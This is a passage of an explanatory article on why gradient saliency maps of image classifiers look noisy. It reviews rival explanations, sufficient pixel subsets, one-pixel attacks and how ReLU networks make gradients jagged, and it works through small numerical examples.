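# Why saliency maps look noisy, and when smoothing them is justified

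## What is a saliency map, and what counts as noise in it?

A saliency map is an image that shows how much each pixel of a photograph influences an image classifier's score for a label, such as "gazelle". Brighter pixels have more influence, by whatever measure the map uses. The classifier is now usually a neural network. Saliency maps are also called sensitivity maps or attribution maps. Researchers use them to investigate why a classifier mislabeled an image, and sometimes to learn about the subject itself, such as which features of a tissue sample go with a good prognosis.

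The simplest way to make a saliency map is to take a derivative, and the result usually looks like television static. Specks cover the gazelle and the grass behind it, and many seem randomly placed. People have argued since at least 2017 about whether the specks reflect something about the network or are a by-product of taking a derivative.

### The class score and its gradient

A classifier with a thousand categories computes a thousand numbers and picks the category with the largest. Each of these numbers is a class score, or logit. A final step called softmax usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, but gradient maps generally start from the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the paper that introduced saliency maps for large image networks, gave one reason in connection with a sister technique: the probability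 of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, gave another, which follows from the chain rule. Write Sᵢ for the score of class i and pᵢ for its probability. Then

∇pᵢ = pᵢ (∇Sᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇Sⱼ).

When pᵢ is close to zero, the factor in front makes the whole expression close to zero. The same happens when pᵢ is close to one, because the sum is then almost exactly ∇Sᵢ and the terms in the bracket nearly cancel. A map made from probabilities would therefore be almost blank when the network is most certain.

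The raw gradient map is the derivative of the class score S with respect to the image x:

M(x) = ∂S/∂x.

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value changes and all the others stay fixed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which raising the red value of a single pixel from 232 to 233 lowers the network's confidence in "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%. Dividing that change in confidence by the size of the step approximates one entry. The gradient for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, and backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, computes all of them in one forward and one backward pass.

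Simonyan and colleagues justified treating a rate of change as a measure of importance by starting from the linear case. If the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, S = w·x + b, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The argument holds only where the approximation is accurate, and most of the later problems concern how far from the image that is.

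### Sensitivity and contribution

Even in the linear case, "how much the pixel matters" can mean two things. Suppose a classifier with b = 0 takes images of four pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Pixel | Value | Weight (sensitivity) | Weight × value (contribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 4 | 0.0 |

The score is the sum of the last column, 0.6. The raw gradient map is the column of weights, so pixel 4 is the brightest and pixel 1 the dimmest. Ranking the pixels by contribution reverses the order. Pixel 1 contributes the most to the score, and pixel 4, which is black, contributes nothing. Both rankings are correct. Brightening pixel 4 by 0.1 raises the score by 0.4, more than the same change to any other pixel would. Blacking out pixel 1 lowers the score by 0.9, while blacking out pixel 4 has no effect.

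Contribution, unlike sensitivity, depends on a reference point, the pixel value that counts as "off". If we store the same images with black as 1 and white as 0, and adjust the classifier so that it gives the same scores, the weights change sign but keep their sizes. The contributions become −0.1, −2.7, 1.4 and −4.0, plus a constant of 6, and pixel 4 moves from last place to first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is a survey of methods that divide credit for a prediction among its inputs. Sarpong and Commey count the reference point among five choices that determine what an attribution means, and complain that users rarely see these choices.

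For a linear classifier, multiplying the gradient by the input converts one column into the other. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) recommended the same multiplication for deep networks, to estimate how the output would change if the input went to zero. For deep networks the result is only an estimate, because it assumes that the slope measured at one point stays constant all the way to zero, or black.

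### What the display adds

A gradient has three signed numbers for each pixel of a colour image, and researchers must choose how to display them as a picture. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values and kept the largest of the three at each pixel. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), which gave its name to the method of averaging the maps of many noisy copies of an image, describes the choice of display as "surprisingly nuanced".

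Taking the absolute value of the gradient discards the difference between a pixel that raises the score when it brightens and one that lowers it. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer maps on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They suggested that this is because a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign, though the ball matters equally in both. Handwritten digits are always white on black, so for them the sign is informative and worth keeping.

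Discarding the signs can also hide a failure. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Maps from gradient times input, and from a related method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, still looked so much like the originals that a viewer would not have noticed that most of what the network had learned was gone. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The plain gradient map did visibly change.

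How noisy a map looks also depends partly on how its values are converted to grey levels. In most gradient maps, a few pixels have values far above the rest. Suppose typical values lie near 1, the 99th percentile is 5 and the largest value is 100. If white stands for 100, a typical pixel gets 1% of full brightness and the map looks black with a few bright dots. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap values at the 99th percentile. White now stands for 5, so a typical pixel rises to 20% brightness and faint specks that were invisible before appear across the map. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 are fully white because the top 1% of values are all shown as white. Maps from two papers are therefore hard to compare by eye unless both papers report how they converted values to grey levels. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the 2013 paper did not report this.

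Multiplying the gradient by the image makes the saliency map sharper and simpler, but some of that sharpness comes from the image itself. A black-and-white edge in the image produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. Black pixels have a value of zero, so their product is always zero, and the map won't highlight a black ball on a white background even if the classifier recognises it correctly.

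### Three things called noise

The word "noise" in this literature covers at least three observations, and they can come apart.

Noise in a saliency map most often means visual scatter across a single map, with high values in places where a person sees no reason for them. People judge this by eye, and a map that looks scattered may still contain useful information. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest, although their network had not been trained on boxes. Allowed five guesses per image, they got 46.4% of test images wrong, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained only to classify images, though they needed a colour-based segmentation step to turn each map into an object outline. For the published pictures, they also averaged ten maps from cropped and mirrored versions of each image, so even the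 earliest examples were partly smoothed.

How the scatter looks also depends on the network. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, compared two convolutional networks with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The transformer's maps had a visible block structure that followed its patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Those maps were gradients of a similarity score between a training image and a test image, and had already been smoothed, so they are only suggestive evidence about raw gradient maps.

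Another complaint is that the map changes between nearly identical images. Smilkov and colleagues added random noise too faint to see to a photograph, then tracked the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values along the straight line from the original to the altered copy. Although the network classified every image along the line correctly, the derivatives swung widely, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient. This example covers only one pixel along one random line, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) argued more broadly that two similar images with the same prediction can receive very different maps when an attacker chooses the change.

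Finally, the map changes between networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the random order in which they see the training images. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on each of several small image collections. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the accuracies of all 30 were within two percentage points of one another. For every image, they divided the size of the average map by the size of the spread around it. The mean ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59, depending on the collection; at 0.59, the spread is about 70% larger than the average map. For one photograph of a golf ball, the highlighted areas hardly overlapped from one network to another. In a separate comparison, fixing the starting weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83, but a good deal of variation remained because of the order of the images.

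Whether this last kind of variation is a defect depends on what the map is for. Someone who wants to know what gazelles look like in general should worry when equally accurate networks give different maps, but someone debugging a particular network wants to see its peculiarities. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) makes the same point about tracing a misclassification.

The four-pixel classifier shows that a map can have scatter without either of the other two kinds of noise. Its weights are 1, 3, −2 and 4, so the values in its map change sharply from one pixel to the next. Yet the map is the same for every image, because the derivative of a linear function is the same everywhere. Woerl and colleagues found that simple linear classifiers also vary little with the random start. They also found that smoothed maps, which look much cleaner, can still differ from one trained network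 to the next. Reducing one kind of noise is therefore not evidence that another has been reduced.

### The rival explanations

The oldest of four explanations for the noise is saturation: an important pixel can have a near-zero gradient because the score has already levelled off. *Not Just a Black Box* raised a version of this in May 2016 for single units inside the network. These units apply the function max(0, x), called ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit stuck at zero has zero gradient but may still carry information. That November, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) extended the point to whole networks and reported that saturation was widespread in GoogleNet, an image classifier of the time. Saturation explains why the gazelle is dim, but the only obvious way it could make the grass bright is through the display.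 If a map is scaled to its own brightest values, the background looks brighter once the object has faded.

Smilkov and colleagues added two more explanations in June 2017. The first, the sparse reliance hypothesis, is that the map is accurate because certain pixels scattered across the image are central to the decision. If so, there is no noise to remove. The second, which they favoured, is that the derivative fluctuates sharply at scales too small to matter, so its value at any one point is largely accidental. They presented this explanation as provisional and called for further evidence to "support or disconfirm" it.

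*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2019) proposes the latest explanation, that irrelevant features pass through the network. During the backward pass, a ReLU unit passes the gradient back unchanged if its input was positive and blocks it if its input was negative. A patch of grass that activates some unit in every layer can therefore end up with a non-zero gradient, even if the grass has little to do with the label. Kim and colleagues also criticized earlier researchers, with some reason, for basing their methods on causes that nobody had rigorously verified.

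More than one of these explanations can apply to the same map. It could have a saturated gazelle, a few background pixels that the network relies on, and many more that it does not. But the explanations imply different next steps. If the network relies on only a few scattered pixels, smoothing destroys information. If the derivative fluctuates, averaging over nearby images is sensible. Saturation requires looking beyond a small neighbourhood of the image, and for irrelevant features Kim and colleagues recommend filtering inside the network.

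In 2017 it was still unclear which explanation was right. Smilkov and colleagues, who proposed a remedy, acknowledged that a priori "we cannot determine if this noise reflects an underlying truth" or has some more superficial source. In October 2025, Bacha and George wrote that "it remains uncertain whether this noise encodes real features of the learned model" or results from the limits of the method. The remark appears in an appendix to a paper on another subject, and their next paragraph justifies smoothing by the fluctuation hypothesis anyway. I think this is typical of practitioners, who concede that the question is open and carry on. The raw gradient is still in use. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 methods on vision transformers and convolutional networks, includes it and gives noisy gradients as the reason for SmoothGrad. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency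 Maps* (2026) describes a growing body of work that attributes part of the noise to how the network was trained.

### What a correct derivative may show

The software returns the true rate of change of the score, except at the joins of the ReLU function, where no derivative exists and which an image almost never hits exactly. Mucsányi and colleagues insist that the gradient is correct, but also that this does not make the map a true account of why the network chose its label. Similarly, a spirit level laid on one cobblestone gives the correct tilt of that stone but may not show whether the street runs uphill. A gradient artefact is a pattern in a correct gradient that does not reflect what the decision depends on once pixels change by a noticeable amount.

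*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* makes the same distinction in defence of the method. It argues that saliency measures sensitivity to infinitesimal changes in the input, so two similar images with different sensitivities should get different maps. This is fair, but hardly anyone who looks at a saliency map wants to know about the effect of infinitesimal changes, a question Mucsányi and colleagues call "oddly artificial".

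People want a saliency map to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the network's own behaviour rather than what a person expects to see. A map that highlights only the gazelle is unfaithful if the network relied on the grass, however pleasing the map looks. Mucsányi and colleagues, who call this property soundness, doubt that any explanation much simpler than the network can be completely faithful. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that the question of which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because each depends on its own assumptions.

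They are right about maps in the abstract. But the four explanations are claims about the network, and they can be tested once someone specifies which pixels to change, by how much, and what to replace them with. If the network relies on the specks, altering them by a visible amount should change the score more than altering the same number of pixels elsewhere.

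## Do image classifiers decide on a few scattered pixels?

Some image classifiers can label a photograph from about a twentieth of its pixels, even when those pixels look like random specks to a person. This is the best evidence for the sparse reliance hypothesis, which is that classifiers rely on a few scattered pixels and speckled saliency maps are therefore accurate. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because a classifier can be able to label a photograph from those pixels alone without having relied on them when it was given the whole photograph.

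### Sufficient input subsets

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method behind this finding. Let f be the probability that a network gives to the label it chose, and let x_S be a copy of the image in which only the pixels in the set S keep their values. A mask, here the average pixel value over the whole data set, replaces the other pixels. S is a sufficient input subset if f(x_S) ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen confidence threshold, and no smaller subset of S also reaches τ.

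There are too many possible subsets to check, so the method removes pixels greedily. At each step, it tries masking each remaining pixel in turn and permanently masks the one whose removal leaves the confidence highest. It continues until the image is blank, because the confidence can dip below the threshold τ and recover later. Then it restores pixels in the reverse order of their removal until the confidence reaches τ.

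In the four-pixel classifier from the previous section, the pixels contributed 0.9, 0.3, −0.6 and 0, for a score of 0.6. Suppose that masking a pixel turns it black, and that we mask pixels one at a time while keeping the score at 0.6 or above. We mask pixel 3 first because that raises the score to 1.2. Masking pixel 4 doesn't change the score, since it is already black. Masking pixel 2 then lowers the score to 0.9. Pixel 1 alone is therefore a sufficient subset, and it scores higher than the whole image.

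The greedy search guarantees only that removing any one pixel from the subset takes the confidence below the threshold. It can miss a smaller subset elsewhere in the image.

The search is also slow. An image of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 525,000 runs of the network, and one of 299 by 299 takes about 4 billion. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, therefore devised a faster version for ImageNet. Let Mᵢ be 1 if pixel i is masked and 0 if it is not, and shift the pixel values so that the average is zero. One backward pass gives the derivative of the confidence with respect to every Mᵢ. By the chain rule,

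∂f/∂Mᵢ = −xᵢ · ∂f/∂zᵢ,

where z is the partly masked image and a colour pixel sums the right-hand side over its three channels. This is gradient times input with the sign reversed, an estimate of what masking the pixel would do to the confidence. The algorithm masks the 100 pixels with the highest values, recalculates, and reaches a blank image in about 900 steps. The final subset is still guaranteed to be sufficient, because the algorithm checks it on the network itself, but it may be larger than the one an exhaustive greedy search would find.

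### Fifty pixels out of a thousand

Carter and colleagues applied the slow version to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Among images that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, the subset of pixels that preserved this confidence covered 2.2% to 2.5% of the image on average, or 22 to 26 pixels.

They then kept 5% of every test image, about 51 pixels. ResNet18 classified 94.76% of these reduced images correctly, against 95.17% of whole images. The other two networks, ResNet20 and VGG16, also lost less than half a percentage point. With 51 randomly chosen pixels, all three networks fell to about 10% accuracy, the level expected by chance.

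The accuracies match closely partly because Carter and colleagues selected pixels to preserve whatever label the network had given the whole image, right or wrong. The unchanged accuracy therefore means only that the label nearly always stayed the same. It is still surprising that 51 pixels are enough to preserve it.

People could not do the same. Four volunteers sorted 100 of these images into the ten classes and got 19.2% right when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when shown 30%, and 68.2% when shown half. People get roughly 94% of whole images right. The sample is small, but the gap is very large.

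After correcting for overconfidence, a known fault of neural networks, Carter and colleagues still found pixel subsets that averaged less than a tenth of the image. They rescaled each network's probabilities to match its actual accuracy and searched again. The average subset grew to only 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and 3.5% for ResNet18. It grew to 8.3% for VGG16, but only 23 images still reached 99% confidence with that network.

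On ImageNet, they used the faster search on Inception v3, a pretrained convolutional network. It needed 9.1% of an image on average to keep 90% confidence. That is about 8,200 pixels, too many to call "a few". Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. Many of the pixels the network needed lay outside the object, often along the image border. In a pizza image, these pixels traced the plate and the table behind it.

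The ImageNet result also varied widely between networks. When Carter and colleagues kept 10% of each image, Inception v3's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.9%, but ResNet50's fell from 76.1% to 45.1%. Either ResNet50 relies on more of the image or the faster search works less well on it.

These experiments refute the common argument that speckled maps must be wrong because they make no sense to people. A network can reach a confident and correct answer from pixels that look meaningless to a person, so a faithful map of that network might well look like static. Carter and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and criticise methods that push saliency maps towards what people expect.

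### Changing a single pixel

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one pixel in each image. Their search started with 400 candidate changes, each a position and a colour. In every round, it combined candidates into new ones and kept those that changed the network's output more. It needed only the network's probabilities, not its gradients.

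Altering one pixel changed the predicted label for 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of 500 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images on three convolutional networks. The paper's better-known figures of 64% to 73% come from another version of the dataset, which included blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged images and some that the networks already misclassified. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 16% of 150 images with AlexNet, an early network that classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly.

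Changing one pixel can sometimes change the label, but this is weak support for the sparse reliance hypothesis. The attacker can change the pixel to any colour. In the runs where Su and colleagues report the average change, it was between 123 and 158 in each colour channel, on a scale of 0 to 255. A pixel that changes the label when it is turned bright yellow may have played no part in the original decision. The effect of such a large change is also poor evidence about the gradient, which measures the effect of changes too small to see.

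On the damaged version of CIFAR-10, random changes to random pixels also succeeded on 16% to 50% of images, depending on the network. Su and colleagues conclude that vulnerable pixels are quite common. This suggests that some images are close to the border between two classes, where many different small changes would move them across it, rather than that each image has a few special pixels.

### Enough, but not necessarily needed

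A set of pixels is sufficient if keeping it preserves the decision, and necessary if removing it destroys the decision. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both terms precisely, using a tolerance ε. A set is sufficient if the network's average output stays within ε of the original when the set is fixed and all other pixels vary. It is necessary if varying only the set brings the average output within ε of what the network would give with no information about the image.

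A group of pixels can be sufficient for a classification without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. *What made you do this?* discusses classifiers that behave like a logical OR or a logical AND. Suppose one group of pixels shows a gazelle's horns and gives evidence A = 0.95, another shows its legs and gives B = 0.93, and the threshold is 0.9. If the score is max(A, B), either group is sufficient and neither is necessary, because the other group alone keeps the score above the threshold. If the score is min(A, B), both groups are necessary and neither is sufficient.

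Raw gradient maps don't distinguish these classifiers, because both maps leave half of the relevant pixels dark. The first classifier takes a maximum, whose derivative is the derivative of its largest term, so its map shows only the horns. The second takes a minimum, whose derivative is that of its smallest term, so its map shows only the legs.

Real images often contain more than one set of pixels sufficient for the classifier's decision. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) divided images into 49 patches and searched for minimal combinations that kept most of a network's confidence. It typically found several per image, for both transformers and convolutional networks. The original algorithm of Carter, Mueller and colleagues can also look for multiple sets, by masking each one it finds and searching the remaining pixels until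 they no longer support the decision. For CIFAR-10, however, they stopped at one set per image, so their main results don't show whether the other 97% of the pixels would have supported the decision just as well.

The subsets that Carter and colleagues found were probably partly accidental. When they also ran the faster algorithm on CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time, it chose pixels near the edges of the image, where the slow one had produced a different pattern. The pixels that the slow algorithm chose for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom border, because many pixels had the same effect on the confidence and the program always broke ties in the same way. When they added noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the network's outputs, enough to break ties at random, the cluster moved to the middle of the image.

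Carter and colleagues reply that every subset is valid, since they checked each one on the network. Each subset is indeed sufficient for the network's decision, but a saliency map is supposed to show which pixels influenced that decision. A set of pixels that moves across the image when the tie-breaking rule changes cannot show this.

### Images that look like no photograph

A CIFAR-10 image with 95% of its pixels masked is a flat field with about 50 coloured dots. The training data contains nothing like it, so the network's confidence may reflect how it handles dots on a blank field more than how it classified the original photograph. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) argues more generally that removing features can create artefacts that make the remaining subset look sufficient when it isn't.

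Carter and colleagues make the same argument in reverse. They trained new networks on the 5% remnants and tested them on whole images, where accuracy was only 21% to 42%. They attribute this to whole images being "highly out-of-distribution" for such networks. The remnants are just as out-of-distribution for a network trained on whole images.

The results on random subsets support this worry. A ResNet18 trained on whole images is 10% accurate on random 5% subsets of the pixels, but one trained on random subsets is 51% accurate. The random pixels therefore contain a lot of information about the label that the ordinary network can't use. It fails on nearly all images of this kind, and the search finds the rare exceptions by trying hundreds of masks at almost every step and keeping the one that gives the highest confidence. On average, the networks were 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident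 on the pixels the search kept than on the whole images. This can happen because the search discards evidence against the label first, as in the four-pixel example.

Subsets chosen in this way work poorly on other networks. The 5% subsets from one ResNet18 gave 94.8% accuracy on that network. Accuracy was only 25.8% on a second ResNet18 with the same design and training data but a different random start, 29.2% on ResNet20, and 27.5% on VGG16. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that many different patterns in the data can support an accurate classifier and that each network learns its own. That may be right, and it would fit the finding of Woerl and colleagues that equally accurate networks produce different gradient maps. But subsets would also transfer poorly if the search exploited quirks in how a particular network responds to dots on a blank field, and the transfer result can't distinguish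 between these explanations.

Training with missing pixels ought to help, and Carter and colleagues tried a mild version, deleting a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. The sufficient subsets grew. They attribute this to random deletion disrupting spurious patterns. It is equally possible that masks caused fewer errors in these networks because the networks had been trained on partly masked images.

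### When the mask gives away the label

Carter and colleagues' best evidence that the scattered pixels are not an artefact is a retraining experiment. They kept 5% of the pixels in every training image, trained new networks on only those pixels, and tested them on test images reduced in the same way. The new ResNet18 networks averaged 94.96% accuracy, almost the same as with whole images. The argument is that a new network could not learn from these pixels if they were an artefact of one network.

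A classifier could decide on a few scattered pixels if the choice of pixels itself reveals the label. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together on handwritten digits. The first received the whole digit and selected a single pixel, and the second classified the digit from that pixel alone with 96.0% accuracy. When they gave the same pixels to a network trained on randomly masked digits, its accuracy was 11.4%, barely above chance. The pixel's value was nearly useless for identifying the digit, because the first network had already classified it and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

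Jethani and colleagues warn that retraining on masked images allows a new network to learn such a code. Carter and colleagues' case differs because they did not train a selector to cooperate with a second network, but a network still chose which pixels to keep, separately for each label. Carter and colleagues used the predicted label instead of the true one to avoid leaking the right answer, but this helps little when the prediction is right about 95% of the time.

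Their supplement contains evidence of a leak, although they read it differently. They also trained each type of network on pixels that another type had chosen:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on whole images | Network trained on those pixels | Its usual accuracy on whole images | Its accuracy on the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | ResNet20 | 92.52% | 94.88% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | VGG16 | 93.69% | 94.88% |
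| ResNet20 | 92.52% | ResNet18 | 95.17% | 92.53% |
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | VGG16 | 93.69% | 92.47% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.05% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | ResNet18 | 95.17% | 92.57% |

ResNet20 is more accurate with 5% of an image's pixels than with all of them when ResNet18 selects the 5%. ResNet18 is less accurate than usual with pixels selected by ResNet20, and its accuracy almost exactly matches ResNet20's own. Deleting 95% of an image cannot add information about its content. The obvious explanation is that the selected pixels encode the first network's prediction, including its mistakes, and the second network learns to decode it.

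Carter and colleagues take the table as proof that the pixels hold valid signals regardless of architecture. The pixels may hold some, but the classifier's decision could be encoded in the colours of the surviving pixels, in their positions, or in both. Training a network on the positions alone, with the colours removed, would help to separate these possibilities. Until someone does this, the retraining experiment is weak evidence that the photographs themselves contain such signals.

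The ImageNet result is less impressive. Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy when trained and tested on chosen 10% subsets of pixels, and 64.5% on random ones. When the model was allowed five guesses instead of one, the random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4% against 83.7%. A random tenth of an ImageNet photograph's pixels therefore gives a network most of what it can learn from a chosen tenth.

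### Newer networks

Carter and colleagues tried their faster search on one vision transformer and printed examples that looked as meaningless as their other examples, but they gave no averages. Nobody seems to have repeated their full experiment on networks released since 2024. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) comes closest, covering 15 ImageNet classifiers with weights from February 2024, six of them transformers.

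Kelly and colleagues used a different search. Their program covers large blocks of the image in various combinations, records which combinations preserve the label, and divides the successful blocks into smaller ones. After 20 rounds from different random starting blocks, each pixel has a score for how much it helped preserve the label. The program then adds pixels to a blank image in order of score until the classifier ranks the original label first again.

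The average subset ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt-V2, a modernised convolutional network, to 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. The averages were between 10% and 16% for three standard vision transformers, and between 5% and 7% for three from the EVA family, a variant whose pretraining is designed to scale to very large models. Small sufficient subsets therefore occur in newer architectures as well as in old convolutional networks.

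Inception v3 needed 23.9% of the image in Kelly and colleagues' experiment but 9.1% in Carter and colleagues' earlier one, even though Kelly and colleagues required only that the label come first, at any confidence. The choice of images may explain some of the gap, since Carter and colleagues used only images that the network classified with at least 90% confidence. Misclassified images also had larger subsets than correctly classified ones in Kelly and colleagues' ImageNet data, but smaller subsets in Carter and colleagues' CIFAR-10 data.

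The two groups also disagree about where the pixels are. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests in which their program's subsets almost always fell inside, or overlapped, the outline a person had drawn around the object, but Carter and colleagues found theirs mostly outside it. A search that starts from large blocks probably favours connected regions, while one that removes pixels individually or in scattered batches does not. The scatter in Carter and colleagues' subsets could therefore come from the search as much as from the network.

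### Do the subsets match the bright pixels of a gradient map?

Even if every objection so far fails and a network does decide on 50 scattered pixels, the raw gradient map would be accurate only if it highlighted those 50. No published study seems to have measured how much sufficient pixel subsets overlap with the pixels highlighted by raw gradient maps of the same images.

The closest evidence is a remark in Carter and colleagues' supplement that the most salient pixels on ImageNet were often "eliminated first", which suggests that the pixels sufficient for a decision are often not the brightest ones in a saliency map. The remark is weak evidence because they don't define saliency or show a gradient map, but the four-pixel classifier shows how it could be true. The sufficient subset there was pixel 1, which has the smallest weight and is the dimmest pixel in the raw gradient map. Pixel 3,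 twice as bright in the map, was eliminated first because it counted against the label. Pixel 4, the brightest in the map, was eliminated second because it was black in the image and contributed nothing.

This holds for linear classifiers in general. *What made you do this?* shows that, for a linear classifier, the first subset the search finds consists of the features with the largest contributions, measured from the average input. A raw gradient map shows only the weights, so it can differ from the sufficient subset even where the gradient is stable and free of artefacts.

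Carter, Mueller and colleagues also ranked the words in beer reviews using integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. When they kept only as many top-ranked words as the sufficient subset contained, the network's prediction often fell well short of the threshold. This is only a hint that high-ranking features and sufficient ones can differ for raw gradients on photographs, because the test used text and integrated gradients.

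The missing experiment would test whether a network still assigns the same label when it sees only the 5% of pixels that are brightest in the raw gradient map, and whether the label changes when those pixels are masked. It would be easy to run on any network, old or new. Pixel-removal tests already do the second part, but their results are also hard to interpret because masked images differ from the images the network was trained on.

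## How does a network's structure make its gradient jagged?

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. The gradient is constant within a region and jumps at the border, so two images that look identical can have different saliency maps even when their scores are almost the same. This holds for any ReLU network, trained or not. It is less clear how large the jumps are in networks used in practice, and whether they produce the specks in saliency maps.

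### Linear pieces

A ReLU unit is piecewise linear, because it passes its input along when it is on and outputs zero when it is off. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a chain of piecewise linear functions is itself piecewise linear, so the space of possible images divides into regions, and within each region the class score has the form w·x + b. The raw gradient map is the w of whichever region contains the image.

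Two units and two pixels are enough to show the effect. Let

S = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

with pixel values x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.401. Both units are on, the score is 0.200 and the gradient is (2, 0), so pixel 1 is white in the map and pixel 2 is black. Now darken pixel 2 to 0.399, which is half a grey level in an ordinary digital image. The second unit switches off. The score barely moves, to 0.201, but the gradient becomes (1, −1). In a map of absolute values, the two pixels are now equally bright.

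### Flat pieces

A region can also be flat in the direction of an important pixel, which is called saturation. Suppose the score depends on a single pixel x through S = 1 − ReLU(1 − 4x). The score rises from 0 to 1 as x increases from 0 to 0.25, then stays at 1. At x = 0.8 the derivative is zero, so the pixel is black in the raw gradient map, even though blacking it out in the image would lower the score from 1 to 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because 0.8 × 0 is still zero.

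Integrated gradients is a response to this problem, since its path can cross the stretch where the score is still rising. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review of explanation methods, give the formula. With a reference image r, the credit for pixel i is

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (r + t(x − r)) dt.

In the one-pixel example, if black is the reference, the path runs from 0 to 0.8. The slope is 4 for the first 0.25 of the path and zero for the remaining 0.55, so the average slope is 1.25. The pixel's credit is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which is the whole score. In general, the credits of all the pixels add up to the difference in score between the image and the reference.

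The remedy's result depends on the reference. If the reference were white, the path would run from 1 to 0.8. The slope is zero along that whole path, so the same pixel would get no credit.

Saturation hides signal and does not by itself create specks, though it can make existing ones visible. If a background pixel g contributes 0.01g to the score, its derivative of 0.01 becomes the largest in the map when the important pixel saturates. Scaling the map to its brightest value then makes the background pixel white and the important one black. But the background pixel had the same derivative before the important pixel saturated, so saturation does not explain where that derivative came from. Samek and colleagues combine integrated gradients, which correct for saturation, with SmoothGrad, averaging over several random paths to further reduce gradient noise. They would have little reason to do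 so if correcting for saturation removed the noise.

### A sawtooth from twenty units

To produce a bright speck, a network needs a pixel whose derivative is large even though the pixel matters little. A deep network can produce one with very few units. The standard example is the tent map,

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2),

for x between 0 and 1. Up to 1/2, only the first unit is on, and T(x) = 2x. Beyond 1/2, the second unit takes 4 off the slope, and T(x) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the output of one tent map is a valid input to the next, so a deep network can stack identical copies.

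*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) explains why each extra copy of T doubles the number of peaks. Over the first half of its input range, T rises from 0 to 1, so a second copy applied to T's output traces a complete tent. Over the second half, T falls from 1 to 0, and the second copy traces another tent. By the same reasoning, k copies give 2^(k−1) peaks.

Ten copies use 20 ReLU units and give 512 peaks, with 1,024 linear pieces. The output still lies between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, each copy multiplies the slope by 2 if the value entering it is below 1/2 and by −2 if it is above. After ten copies, the slope is 1024 if the value was above 1/2 an even number of times and −1024 if it was above an odd number of times.

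Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 levels, so neighbouring grey levels are 1/255 apart. Each linear piece of the sawtooth is only 1/1024 wide, so the slope changes sign about four times between one grey level and the next. The derivative at x = 0 implies that brightening the pixel by one grey level will raise the output by about 4. The actual rise is 0.016, and a rise of 4 is impossible because the output never exceeds 1.

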